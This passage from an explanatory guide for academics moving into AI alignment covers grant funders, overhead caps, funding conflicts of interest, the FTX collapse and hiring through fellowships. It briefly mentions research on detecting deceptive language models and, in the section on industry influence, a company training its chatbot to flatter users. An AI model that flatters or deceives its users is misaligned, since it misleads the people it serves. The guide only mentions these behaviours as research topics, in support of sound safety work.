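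Doctoral students are the hardest cost to fit into a grant. They need funding for four or five years, but the median grant at these universities was $300,000 over three years. Professors fund the remaining time from their next grant, or the department pays the student to teach. A laboratory with a steady supply of grants can manage this, but a researcher with one alignment grant and no clear prospect of another can't safely promise to fund a student's whole doctorate.

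### What AI safety funders offer

Federal agencies have limited interest in alignment research, according to Transformer, and their money can be slow to arrive. *American Science Should Take a Lot More Risks* (2025), from the Washington think tank IFP, reports that waits can last up to 20 months and that project leaders spend nearly half their time on administration. Philanthropic funders usually decide faster, but they tend to give smaller or shorter grants and to pay much less overhead.

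The most important rule for a university is Coefficient Giving's limit on overhead. Its *Policy on Indirect Costs* caps overhead at 10% of direct costs and doesn't allow the university to charge any on money it passes to a partner institution. A $100 request that includes $10 of overhead breaks the rule, because $10 is about 11% of the $90 in direct costs.

The Long-Term Future Fund, which supported many independent researchers, is closing. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that its managers decided to step back and that donors had trusted them in particular to spend the money well. EA Funds, which housed it, has started a replacement, the Transformative AI Fund. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* says the organisation is betting that a lot of philanthropic money will soon arrive and that too few organisations in the field are ready for it.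 The new fund therefore makes early, quick grants and accepts that some projects will fail.

The old Long-Term Future Fund often paid people who were changing career, and *Announcing the Q1 2025 Long-Term Future Fund grant round* promised decisions about six weeks after the deadline. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* takes applications at any time. The old fund's managers have moved almost all its applications to another new scheme, Lightcone Commons, in which evaluators rank projects and donors choose whose rankings to follow. Its first round should give away $15 million to $25 million, and later rounds should follow about every three months.

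The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommends grants, which other organizations pay. Most of the money comes from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. A full round takes six to eight months, but most applicants for its faster "Speculation Grants" hear within a month. An application normally needs a Speculation Grant to enter a full round, so the fact that over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received one doesn't show that these grants are easy to get.

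Universities can add their own obstacles. In 2025 the University of Southern California allowed only one SFF application from the whole institution, according to USC's *Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) S-Process Grant*. Professors had to compete internally, with a deadline five weeks before SFF's. SFF's 2026 rules let each university send several applications from different laboratories, so applicants may want to check that their research office isn't using an old rule.

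Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy, had two suitable calls in 2026, according to *Funding*, a directory of AI safety funders. One was for work on the science of trustworthy AI, and the other was for new ways to detect deceptive behaviour in language models. Both closed in May.

UK AISI invites outsiders more openly than other funders do. In its guidance for the Alignment Project, it welcomed researchers "just beginning to explore" the subject and those from fields that had never considered it. But UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) added that applications were less likely to be approved without evidence of successful work in the field. A professor with a strong record in her own discipline and a collaborator from alignment would probably satisfy both the guidance and the clarification.

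UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* also ruled out paying for training, on the grounds that teams should already have the skills they need. An outside researcher who wants training in machine learning would have to find the money elsewhere. UK AISI will support a doctoral student during a project but not for a full four-year degree.

The first round had a tight schedule. Applications were due on September 10, 2025, and shortlisted teams had until October 15 to finish a full proposal with help from a UK AISI researcher. Decisions were due between November 5 and 19. UK AISI wanted projects to begin within about two weeks of signing, though it allowed extra time for hiring. It pays monthly in arrears, so the university has to spend its own money first. The agreement is with the university, and it ends if the researcher moves to another university.

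In March 2026, UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* told applicants to expect a new round that summer. By August, its *The Alignment Project* called a similar programme in 2026 unlikely, though it expected other academic grants to follow. UK AISI's smaller Challenge Fund, described in *Grants*, is for work on security, such as cyber-attacks and misuse, so it would suit a criminologist better than a theorist. ARIA, another British public agency, required most applicants to its Safeguarded AI programme to do more than half the work in the UK, according to *Safeguarded AI TA2 Phase 1 Proposal Guidelines* (2025).

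| Funder | Usual amount and length | Overhead for a university | Who can receive the money | Openness to other disciplines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Varies widely | Up to 10% of direct costs; none on subgrants | Universities, non-profits, individuals | Has funded mathematicians and complexity theorists |
| Transformative AI Fund | $10,000 to $150,000; rarely over $300,000 | Ask before applying | Individuals, new organisations, existing ones with a new project | Its predecessor welcomed career changers |
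| SFF | A share of $20 million to $40 million in 2026 | Ask before applying | Non-profits, universities, some companies; individuals only through a host | Separate 2026 rounds on climate, animal welfare and human enhancement |
| Schmidt Sciences | Up to $5 million for trustworthy AI; $300,000 to $1 million for interpretability | Ask before applying | Depends on the call | Technical research |
| Alignment Project | £50,000 to £1 million; 4 to 6 months if UK AISI pays, otherwise 6 to 24 | None, 20% of labour costs, or a calculated amount | Universities, non-profits, companies | Invited explicitly |
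| UK AISI Challenge Fund | £50,000 to £200,000 | Ask before applying | Universities and non-profits in any country | Security topics |
| US federal agencies | Often about $300,000 over three years | Negotiated; 58% on average at the NIH | Mostly institutions | All sciences, but little for alignment |

### Whether to look for more money or more time

Myers and Tham also asked professors to imagine receiving an unexpected grant to spend on any research. The amount varied at random from $100,000 to $2 million and the length from two to ten years. From a list of five changes the grant would let them make, professors chose the two most important. The most popular choice was enlarging ongoing projects, at 61%, while 53% chose riskier projects. Only 33% chose work less related to what they already did.

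Larger grants made professors more likely to expand existing projects and less likely to try a new direction. This may be because a new direction needs people with particular skills, who are hard to find quickly whatever the budget. The effect on new directions was small, about five percentage points between a $100,000 grant and a $2 million one, and was no longer statistically significant after Myers and Tham corrected for multiple comparisons.

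Longer grants encouraged risk, but only among professors with tenure. Doubling a grant's length raised the share choosing riskier projects by about seven percentage points more among tenured professors than among those without tenure. Most professors valued money more than time. They would give up about $57,000 of an average $782,000 grant for one more year, or only $34,000 when the 10% of respondents most willing to make that trade are excluded.

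These answers are about an imaginary grant, and only 3.3% of survey recipients completed it, although those who did resembled the rest in funding and publications. Myers and Tham conclude that a grant's design affects who applies more than it affects what the winners do. For an outside researcher, the results suggest that a $100,000 grant isn't too small for a first alignment project. A tenured professor with a risky question has some reason to ask for a longer grant, but a colleague without tenure may gain little from one, since the university will judge her on its own schedule.

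### What a 10% cap costs the university

Suppose the psychologist wants $400,000 in direct costs for two years. Most of it pays for a postdoctoral researcher, part of a student's stipend and her own summer salary. She passes $85,000 to a collaborator at another institution. The table compares a federal grant at the average negotiated indirect cost rate of 58% with a grant from Coefficient Giving. The federal calculation here applies the rate to only the first $25,000 of the subgrant, the limit given in GiveWell's *Policy on Indirect Costs* (2023), although newer federal rules allow more.

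| Item | Direct cost | Counted at the federal rate | Counted by Coefficient Giving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaries and stipend | $240,000 | $240,000 | $240,000 |
| Student's tuition | $40,000 | $0 | $40,000 |
| Participants and computing | $35,000 | $35,000 | $35,000 |
| Collaborator's subgrant | $85,000 | $25,000 | $0 |
| Total | $400,000 | $300,000 | $315,000 |
| Overhead | | $174,000 | $31,500 |

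The university receives $142,500 less from Coefficient Giving. At Chicago's 64% rate, the difference would be $160,500. If the Alignment Project paid for the same work and she chose its simplest option, 20% of labour costs, the overhead would be about $48,000. She could instead ask UK AISI for a calculated amount, but its staff would have to review the calculation.

The university loses $142,500 only if the psychologist would otherwise have won a federal grant for the same period, but a dean who looks only at that figure will be tempted to refuse. If she would otherwise have had no grant, the university loses only the amount by which the project's added costs exceed $31,500. Those costs may be little more than some accounting and an ethics review for a psychologist with a small group, who already has an office, but they would be much higher for a biologist who needs another laboratory.

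Universities reply that someone still has to pay for overhead such as buildings. *Indirect Costs*, from Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, explains that when a funder doesn't cover overhead, the Faculty pays from money meant for other priorities. In November 2025, Harvard began a pilot that sets a minimum overhead rate of 15% on foundation grants. Professors can still accept a grant with a lower cap if they recover the difference another way, such as by charging part of their normal salary to the grant.

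In the psychologist's case, five percentage points of $315,000 is $15,750, almost exactly a tenth of the average salary in Myers and Tham's survey. If the grant paid that tenth, the university would save the same amount, but she would have to fit the cost into the budget, probably by cutting someone else's hours.

Smaller universities are less able to make such arrangements. *Capped Costs, Increasing Pressures*, from the American teachers' union NEA, points out that they have fewer endowments and donors to make up unpaid overhead. A regional university might therefore turn down a grant that Harvard could accept, even if the researcher there needs it more.

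### Why funders set caps

Donors want their money to go to the project they chose, and general university costs seem to them like someone else's responsibility. IFP, which supports paying for research infrastructure, concedes that expenses tend to rise when the government promises to cover them. Coefficient Giving's ban on overhead for subgrants also stops two institutions from charging overhead on the same dollar.

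A funder's published cap can also help the researcher. Some universities waive their usual rate only when the funder applies a written limit to every applicant, so a professor can show them the public policy instead of negotiating alone.

AI safety donors aren't unusual in this respect. Carnegie Mellon's *Foundation Relations Administrative Fee Information* lists the Gates Foundation's limit for US universities as 10%, and some smaller foundations pay nothing. But the Ford Foundation came to think its 10% limit was too low. A text reproduced by the University of California acknowledges that Ford had been among the "willing participants in this charade" of pretending that projects cost less than they do. Carnegie Mellon now lists Ford at 20%.

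Ford's admission is good evidence that 10% falls short of the average cost of hosting research. It doesn't show what one more alignment project costs a psychology department, which is probably a good deal less.

### The dispute over federal overhead

In February 2025 the US government tried to bring its own overhead payments down to a similar level, when the NIH (2025) announced a flat 15% rate for all its grants. About $9 billion of the $35 billion the agency spent on competitive grants in 2023 went to overhead. IFP estimated that the change would cut biomedical funding by $4 billion a year.

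Courts blocked the cap, according to *Report Delves Into How Indirect Rate Cost Policies Differ*, a digest of education news. Science's *U.S. academics call for reforms in research overhead payments* (2025) describes an alternative that university associations drew up in the meantime, a simpler system meant to recover the full cost of research.

According to Granted AI's *The 15% Overhead Cap Is Dead*, the government eventually gave up on the cap about 14 months after the start, in roughly April 2026. Granted AI sells tools to grant applicants and has reason to make the outcome sound dramatic. If its account is right, universities still had their negotiated overhead rates at the start of autumn 2026.

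If the cap had survived, universities would have received little more overhead from the NIH than from Coefficient Giving, and deans would have had less reason to prefer federal money. It didn't survive, so the gap is as wide as before, and universities have spent more than a year calculating what overhead is worth to them. Harvard set its 15% minimum in the middle of the dispute, though it isn't clear that the dispute led to it. A professor who got a waiver in 2023 may not get one from the same office now.

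### Ways round the gap

Researchers have several alternatives to an ordinary grant with a low cap. The fees and limits in the table are typical but vary between universities and hosts.

| Route | Who receives the money | What the institution takes | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gift to the university | The university, for the professor's research | A gift fee, often lower than grant overhead | The funder can't insist on particular results |
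| Grant that buys out teaching | The university | The capped overhead, plus salary it no longer has to pay | Less money for staff, and someone else must teach the course |
| Non-profit as fiscal host | The non-profit | A fee, often 5% to 10% | No automatic use of the university's ethics board, students or laboratories |
| Consultancy | The professor personally | Nothing | Pays for her time only, and the income is taxable |

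A funder can use a gift only if it is willing to give up control. UK AISI says its money is neither an unrestricted gift nor a contract, because it comes with milestones, regular reports and usually a monthly call. SFF doesn't ask for reports, although the body that pays the grant may. A university can also reclassify a gift if it comes with promised results. Harvard charges a fee on gifts too.

Buying out teaching helps most when a professor's main shortage is time. It also gives the department money to hire a replacement, so a head of department may support it even if the research office dislikes the cap. The buyout has to fit the teaching calendar, and a grant that begins in two weeks rarely will.

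A fiscal host is a registered non-profit that receives a grant on behalf of someone who isn't eligible alone. SFF requires independent researchers to have one, and UK AISI may match them with one. A host can also suit a professor who expects to change universities. UK AISI's agreement is with the host, so the grant need not end when she moves, as long as the same non-profit remains the host. She would still need her university's permission, since it may regard research done in her working hours as its own.

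Consulting suits the smallest commitments. Many American universities let professors work for others for about a day a week, and the Alignment Project allows individual consultants as collaborators on a grant held elsewhere. The psychologist could design the human experiments for an alignment non-profit this way, and the non-profit would hire the staff and handle the overhead. If the study needs her own students or participant pool, though, her university will probably insist on a subgrant, and overhead will again be an issue.

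## Deciding whose money to accept

A psychologist who has solved the overhead problem may still hesitate to accept money from a particular donor. Outside the government programmes, most alignment money comes from AI companies and from philanthropists close to effective altruism. People worry that company money produces research that favours the company's products, and that the philanthropists' money lets a small, like-minded group choose what a whole field studies.

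### What companies gain from funding research

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compares technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. Court cases revealed that tobacco companies wanted to look socially responsible, influence universities' decisions, steer scientists' questions and find academics who would speak for them. Their research council boasted in 1986 of nearly 2,600 scientific papers, but most of its money went to work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. Jurors in a 1990 liability trial saw a list of the universities and medical schools it had supported.

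Abdalla and Abdalla looked up the funding of computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. Of those whose funding they could determine, 52% had received money directly from a large technology company. Among those who had published on AI ethics, the share was 58%, and it rose to 97% when doctoral funding and past jobs were counted.

These figures are less damning than they look. Abdalla and Abdalla could not determine the funding sources of 16 of the 49 ethics professors. Their tables also show that companies directly funded 48 of the 83 AI professors with known sources, again 58%, so companies don't seem to have singled out ethicists. Abdalla and Abdalla say they cannot prove that companies intended to influence academics, since no lawsuit has opened the companies' files.

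The tobacco comparison fits alignment in an odd way, because AI companies often advertise the danger of their products. Transformer describes "safety-washing", in which company leaders warn of catastrophe and then cite their safety research as a reason to let them build the technology first. A company's grant to a respected psychologist would support that argument whatever she found. The company has much less reason to pay for research on whether anyone should build such systems.

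### How funding changes a field without fraud

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes "industrial selection", in which a company chooses to fund scientists whose honest work already suits it, then leaves them alone. Those scientists publish more, win promotion and train students, so the field shifts in the company's favour even though nobody has altered a result. Unrestricted gifts don't prevent this, because the influence comes from the choice of recipient.

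Companies can also use different standards for good and bad news. Meta's researchers accepted a benefit to users' well-being as significant if its p-value, which measures how easily chance could produce such a result, was below 0.1. A collaboration that studied possible harms around the 2020 US election corrected for the number of outcomes it tested. It found a 2.6% reduction in votes for Donald Trump after people left the platform, but the correction raised the p-value from 0.015 to 0.076, so the result no longer counted as significant, though it would have passed Meta's test for benefits. Either rule is defensible, but choosing between them according to the question is a problem.

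For *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) measured company ties in a neighbouring field by checking 295 articles on social media in Science, Nature, PNAS and related journals. About half had an author with recent ties to Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, but only 20% disclosed a tie anywhere in the text. Researchers with company ties were over-represented in work on why people share false news and scarce in work on how the platforms themselves behave.

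One would expect that pattern if companies preferred studying their users to studying their products, but Bak-Coleman and West's team could not show that money caused it. Their definition of a tie to a company is also broad, since it includes having co-written a paper with an employee. In alignment, the equivalent would be plenty of money for studying gullible users and little for studying why a company trained its chatbot to flatter them.

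*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (Gnewuch, 2025) found a related pattern in nearly 50,000 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. Company-funded papers had a growing influence on later work and increasingly cited one another. Better equipment could explain much of the influence, but it explains the mutual citation less well.

### What medicine found, and whether it carries over

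The best evidence on how sponsorship affects research comes from medicine. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review of 75 papers, compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report favourable results and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions. If half of the other studies reported favourable results, about 64% of sponsored studies would do so.

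Sponsored trials did no worse on the usual checks of quality and were better at concealing which patients had received which treatment. Good technique therefore doesn't remove the gap, which probably arises earlier, for example when a sponsor picks a weak rival drug for comparison, or later, when it decides which trials to publish. However, a study of cardiovascular trials, *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates*, found no link between company involvement and the size of a treatment's effect. Companies had funded 88% of those trials, though, which left few others for comparison.

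*Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) argues that research on language models resembles medicine because both need costly resources and can earn companies a lot of money. Nobody can yet check how funding affects alignment results as medicine has done for its trials, partly because alignment papers are much more varied. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains that most trial reports declare their funders, and that trials within one area are often similar enough to combine.

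The medical findings probably apply best to a study that tests the sponsor's own model, because the sponsor profits from a favorable result. They apply less well to a theorem about debate, which is true or false whoever paid for it. Even in medicine, according to *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs*, researchers know less about sponsorship of basic science than of clinical trials. A theorist has more reason to worry about which theorems sponsors choose to fund.

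### Access, and helping a company one distrusts

A company that gives a researcher special access to a model can take it away, as Twitter did in 2023 when it ended the free data access that social media researchers used. A scientist whose laboratory depends on such access has a reason not to annoy the company, even if nobody mentions it. Abdalla and Abdalla concede that critical research is nearly impossible without access to company systems, and they want laws that compel companies to grant it. Studies that can use open-weight models avoid this problem.

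Some researchers have a more basic objection. If they think frontier AI could kill everyone, they may not want to make a frontier company's product more reliable and easier to sell. Refusing the company's money only partly solves this, because companies can use published work for free. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (June 2026), written by mathematicians and other scholars, objects that AI developers already train models on mathematical papers and libraries of proofs.

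The research question matters more here than the funder. A test that exposes a model's hidden goals gives regulators grounds to delay its release. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully may make it safer, but it also helps the model's seller.

### A small circle of donors

Researchers considering philanthropic funding may care who the donors are. Coefficient Giving grew out of the philanthropy of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Their fortune supplied most of the $7 billion it has given away, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. A scholar who studies the harms of social media may find it awkward to accept that money.

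Transformer describes close ties between funders and the people they fund. METR, which investigated the Hugging Face break-in, began as a project of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and has hired people from Coefficient Giving and 80,000 Hours. ARC's founder, Paul Christiano, came from OpenAI, later headed safety at the US government's AI testing centre, and is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. The same circle of donors funds MATS and ARENA, another training programme. Transformer's sources generally thought people handled these ties in good faith, but the ties still create the appearance of a conflict of interest.

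A circle this small can also influence which research topics become popular. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. He runs a competing organisation, so he isn't a neutral judge, and researchers also had scientific reasons to like the topic. But a newcomer choosing a problem can't easily tell how much of a topic's popularity comes from its results and how much from its funding.

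Other scholars disagree with effective altruists' priorities and may distrust anyone who takes their money. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, several AI researchers criticised the 2023 AI Impacts survey on the chance of extinction. AI Impacts had received money from Open Philanthropy and other effective-altruist funders. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, declined to take part because he thought many questions assumed the pessimists' view. Katja Grace, who co-led the survey, replied that she had written one of the best pieces against the extinction argument. An outside researcher funded by the same donors can expect similar suspicion, whatever she finds.

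Company money and philanthropic money are also becoming harder to separate. Anthropic's 2021 announcement of its first large investment round listed Jaan Tallinn, the main donor behind SFF, as lead investor, and Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, the founder of Schmidt Sciences, among the participants. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the money it directs from donors other than its founders' foundation more than doubled. Semafor calls Coefficient Giving a favourite of Anthropic executives and expects it to become one of two main channels for donations from the new AI fortunes. TNW, a technology news site, concluded in September that independent scrutiny of frontier AI increasingly depends on how highly investors value frontier AI companies.

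### The collapse of FTX

Donors can lose their wealth after they promise grants. Sam Bankman-Fried, one of effective altruism's largest donors, ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Its Future Fund opened in February 2022 and gave heavily to AI safety and pandemic prevention, including to academics. FTX went bankrupt that November, and the fund's staff resigned together and warned that it would probably fail to honour many of its promised grants. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

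FTX's new managers, who had to repay its customers, asked people who had already received money to return it and reserved the right to sue. They warned that passing the money on to another charity would not settle the claim. American bankruptcy law can allow the recovery of gifts that an insolvent company made in the two years before it filed for bankruptcy, and state laws sometimes cover older gifts, even if the recipient knew nothing about the fraud.

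ARC decided to return its $1.25 million FTX grant because it believed the money morally belonged to customers or creditors. Stanford announced in 2023 that it would return its FTX gifts. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed 80,000 Hours, agreed to pay back about $27 million, the amount it had received from FTX in 2022. Open Philanthropy invited grantees who had lost FTX funding to apply to it instead. This rescued some projects but also left the field more dependent on one funder.

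A professor whose university received the grant would probably not have to repay it herself, though she could lose the project. An independent researcher who took the money personally did not have that protection. It is sensible to hire people only with money that has already arrived, especially when a donor's wealth is mostly shares in one company.

### What can be said for taking the money

Public funders offer few alternatives. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a guide for mathematicians, names four grantmakers, of which only UK AISI is a government body. UK AISI's Alignment Project includes £5.6 million from OpenAI, so a researcher who refuses all company money would have to check the source of even a government grant.

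Refusing money may also leave the work to company staff, whose employers review what they publish. A policy manager at a non-profit complained to Bo and colleagues that much of the evidence comes from companies with a business interest in making their models look robust. This is a good argument for accepting philanthropic money but a weaker one for accepting company money, since an outsider paid by the company is only partly independent.

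Defenders also point out that every funder has interests. Google once dismissed research by a critical non-profit because Oracle, a rival, had funded it. Abdalla and Abdalla found this ironic, since Google was accepting their premise that funding can influence research. But funders differ in how much they stand to gain from a particular result. A government that wants safe AI, for example, gains little from a flattering result about one company's model. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for planning clinical trials, notes that funders also differ in how inclined they are to influence the work.

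Unrestricted gifts free a researcher from a sponsor's instructions, but the sponsor still chooses whom to fund. There is some evidence that philanthropic grantees can criticise their funders. Transformer published its account of Coefficient Giving's ties while Coefficient Giving was its main funder. But this is only one article, and it doesn't show what other grantees chose not to write.

### Refusals and rules

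No established scientist seems to have publicly refused or returned an alignment grant in 2025 or 2026. Academics have instead objected collectively, mostly to AI companies. More than 350 people signed an open letter asking the University of Edinburgh to end its partnership with OpenAI, partly because of the company's links to the US military, according to Times Higher Education's *Edinburgh staff urge university to ditch OpenAI deal* (2026). That contract was for AI tools, though, not research grants.

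The Leiden Declaration, which has more than 2,600 signatories and the endorsement of the International Mathematical Union, asks mathematicians to enter only partnerships that respect its values, but it does not call for a boycott. It also asks mathematical organisations and non-profit research funders to provide legal help for researchers who work with companies, because the companies often have more bargaining power.

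Universities often have their own ties to AI companies. OpenAI's NextGenAI consortium promised $50 million in grants, computing and model access to 15 founding partners, including Harvard, Oxford and MIT, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI launches $50M grant program to help fund academic research*. A professor at one of these institutions can decline the money for her own project, but she can't decline it on her employer's behalf.

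Conferences' sponsorship rules vary widely, and those of FAccT, a leading AI ethics conference, are among the most detailed. Under FAccT's *Sponsorship Policy*, sponsors have no say over papers, speakers or how the conference spends their contributions, and two objections from the steering committee force a vote on a sponsor. Even so, Young, Katell and Krafft (2022) reported unease among colleagues about the conference's corporate ties. When FAccT (2023) reviewed other conferences' rules, it found guidelines at NeurIPS but no policy at ICML. The Association for Computational Linguistics lets its top sponsors support its best-paper awards for $5,000, but states that the selection is independent (ACL, 2026). *Corporate sponsorship of computer science conferences* (2026) finds little research on the effects of such sponsorship.

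### Terms to ask for

A researcher who decides to accept can negotiate, and the university's lawyers may help. Each of these terms guards against a particular problem.

| Term | What it prevents | What it doesn't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom to publish any result | The funder blocks an unwelcome paper | The funder declines to renew the grant |
| No review before release | Delay, and pressure to soften the wording | The researcher softens it unasked |
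| Disclosure of the funder and the terms | Readers mistake sponsored work for independent work | The funder's choice of topic |
| Several funders | One funder's exit ends the project | Funders who share donors or opinions |
| Guaranteed model access until the study ends | The company cuts off access halfway | Worry about access for the next study |
| Freedom to criticise the funder | A contract that forbids public comment | Reluctance to offend a patron |

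A company may insist on some right to review papers before publication because they could reveal a trade secret or a security flaw. The researcher can then offer to let the company review them only for those two things, with the kind of publication deadline described earlier.

Disclosure is the easiest term to ask for, but scientists often neglect it. Bak-Coleman and West's team found ties in 42% of the 227 social media papers whose authors declared no competing interests. Abdalla and Abdalla consider disclosure inadequate because it reveals a conflict without removing it. They favour cutting or severely limiting financial ties, as public health did with tobacco. An alignment researcher who followed that advice would have to turn down most company money and, in many cases, lose the access that comes with it.

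Having several funders appears to reduce bias a little. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials that companies funded alone and in 80% of those with mixed funding. The trials may have differed in other ways, and 80% is still high. The funders also need to have different financial interests. Coefficient Giving and SFF have different donors, but both fortunes have had a stake in Anthropic.

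Medicine's remedies for sponsorship bias include public registration of trials, according to *Does type of funding affect reporting in network meta-analysis?*. The psychologist can likewise register her hypotheses before she queries a model, which makes it harder for her or a sponsor to drop an unwelcome outcome later. If her study tests one company's model, she would still do better to avoid money from that company and its direct competitors, because registration can't stop readers from suspecting that the sponsor paid for the result.

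## Taking a post: selection, pay, location and visas

A grant lets the psychologist study alignment from her own department. If she wants to work inside an alignment team for a year or longer, the team has to choose her from many applicants, and she may have to move her family to California or London.

### How safety organisations choose people

Safety organisations often report that they need senior people. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, which reviews about three years of posts on hiring, finds plenty of programmes that bring young researchers into technical work and too few senior researchers to mentor them. In BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, managers most wanted people who care deeply about AI risk and can lead work independently from the start. A professor who has run a laboratory for 15 years already leads work independently, but the people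 who read her application can't easily tell whether she could do so in alignment.

MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025, mostly about technical work. A senior researcher can supervise only a few people well, so a weak hire takes up time that an organisation can't replace. Interviewees therefore relied mainly on having worked with a candidate or on a recommendation from a colleague they trusted, which they found more informative than credentials, interviews or even publications. Academic references counted for little because, as one interviewee put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant". MATS has some stake in this finding, since its fellowships let organisations watch candidates work, but others in the field describe the same habit.

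Small teams also have little time to read applications. One organisation received 670 for a single post, and hiring teams have described spending between 30 seconds and five minutes on each candidate. At five minutes each, 670 would take about 56 hours. A team would need an afternoon, and probably another psychologist, to judge whether 80 papers on eyewitness memory show that someone could design a good test for deceptive models, whereas a message from a mutual acquaintance takes a minute to read. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently vetted applicants for his new team, Dovetail, told Transformer that a stranger who applies is "literally a random person from the internet", and that hiring someone he already knows is much easier.

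Two sets of interviews from 2026 concern experienced hires. The interviewers, who were trying to enter the field themselves, first approached about 20 safety organisations about operations, management and similar roles. They based their findings on seven interviews, two with the same person, and one written reply. All but one of the participants said or implied that organisations mostly hired through personal connections. One organisation had hired a senior professional with no background in AI safety, who learned enough within weeks and made a large difference. One participant thought a research manager without a research background would struggle, while another thought seniority mattered more.

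The same interviewers then spoke to 18 experienced professionals who were trying to enter AI safety, and to seven people on the hiring side. Thirteen of the professionals, with about 15 years of experience on average, called the move the most complicated career change they had made. One went through eight stages in eight months for a post managing a small team. Nine candidates didn't know which signals organisations were looking for, and three organisations admitted they had trouble reading credentials from outside the field.

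The evidence about career changers is thin and mostly concerns work outside research. Most of the second group came forward after reading the first set of findings, so people with a complaint were probably more likely to take part. The interviewers also didn't separate people who had found posts from those still looking. Still, the finding about personal connections probably applies to scientists, because MATS heard the same from technical teams. Credentials may be less of a problem for scientists, whose papers are public, though a machine-learning researcher may not know which psychology journals are hard to get into. Nobody seems to have measured how long scientists from other fields wait for an answer or how often they succeed.

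Hiring teams have some reason to be cautious. One team found that candidates with impressive operations CVs did surprisingly badly in trial work, while someone with a less obvious background did very well. But posts stay open for months while organisations look for the right person, even though many people in the field expect to run out of time.

The psychologist can improve her chances most by working with someone in alignment before she applies. Her collaborator on her first alignment study can give a hiring manager a credible account of how she scopes a project and what she does when a result turns out to be wrong, which even her most distinguished colleagues in psychology can't do.

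At frontier companies, according to MATS, some staff explore new safety methods while others build them into products. Building them into products takes years of software engineering experience, and companies mostly fill those posts from their own engineers. The exploratory posts are more open to people with a particular expertise. Most organisations currently prefer people who can run experiments quickly within an established line of research. However, a majority of the technical organisations expected people who open new lines of research to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the routine work. This would favour senior scientists, if it happens. The interviewer told a reader that MATS had not formally checked how well the similar report from 2024 had held up.

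### Fellowships and the mid-career applicant

Researchers unknown in the field usually become known through a fellowship. MATS extends more than 80% of its fellowships by 6 to 12 months, and *Anthropic Fellows Program 2026*, an unofficial copy of the company's programme page, reports that over 40% of the first group joined Anthropic full-time. Getting in is hard for everyone. Transformer reports that MATS applications have risen about twentyfold in three years and that its admission rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's.

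Fellowships are designed for people who can leave home for ten weeks. The autumn 2026 MATS fellowship ran from September 28 to December 4, during a teaching term, mostly in Berkeley and London. Free housing and travel make the move workable for a single graduate, but a parent of two would have to leave the children behind or ask whether the offer covers them. The programmes also teach professors some things they already know, such as how to run a project, along with new material.

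Some programmes make allowances for senior researchers. GovAI, a London institute that studies AI governance, acknowledges in *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track* that full-time attendance in person may rule out senior professionals and academics. It invites them to propose changes by email and can sometimes agree to them for "exceptional profiles". A fellowship at Sydney AI Safety offers some flexibility around senior candidates' other commitments. Pivotal, a nine-week programme in London, has a separate rate for senior fellows, and its summer 2026 dates (June 29 to August 28) fell within most universities' long vacation. A part-time programme that began in July required only one week in person, but it was for early-career researchers.

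The Future of Life Institute's *Fellowships*, which had supported doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, took no applications in autumn 2026 while the institute reconsidered the programme. OpenAI (2026) started a Safety Fellowship for external researchers, engineers and practitioners, which runs from September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027. Its priorities include ethics and the oversight of AI agents, so a psychologist could make a plausible case for a place, but its dates overlap two terms at many universities. The MATS Residency, which offers part-time places to some academics on sabbatical, still seems the best fit for an established scientist.

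Some of MATS's interviewees on the hiring side suggested four-week work trials as another route into the field. These would let an organisation see four or five times as many candidates as a fellowship does, though it would get less research out of them. A month is also easier to fit into a summer than a fellowship. Others thought even three months was too short to distinguish an independent researcher from one who works well under close supervision. This concern applies mostly to beginners, since a professor's record already shows whether she can work alone.

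MATS also proposes a standard evaluation that mentors would write for each fellow, covering qualities such as research taste, speed and independence. A mid-career entrant who had worked with an alignment group could ask its leader for the same thing. One experienced professional pointed to the US government's former Presidential Management Fellowship as a model. Graduates of any subject took one assessment that every federal agency recognised, then had two paid years to see whether the work suited them. An equivalent in AI safety would spare applicants from repeating similar tests for each organisation, but dozens of independent employers would have to trust the same assessment, and so far they disagree about what they are looking for.

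### What the move pays

Whether a move means a pay cut depends on where the researcher lives now and who else in the household earns money. Full professors earn more than the $157,000 average in Myers and Tham's survey, and salaries have risen since, so the comparison below assumes a salary of $180,000.

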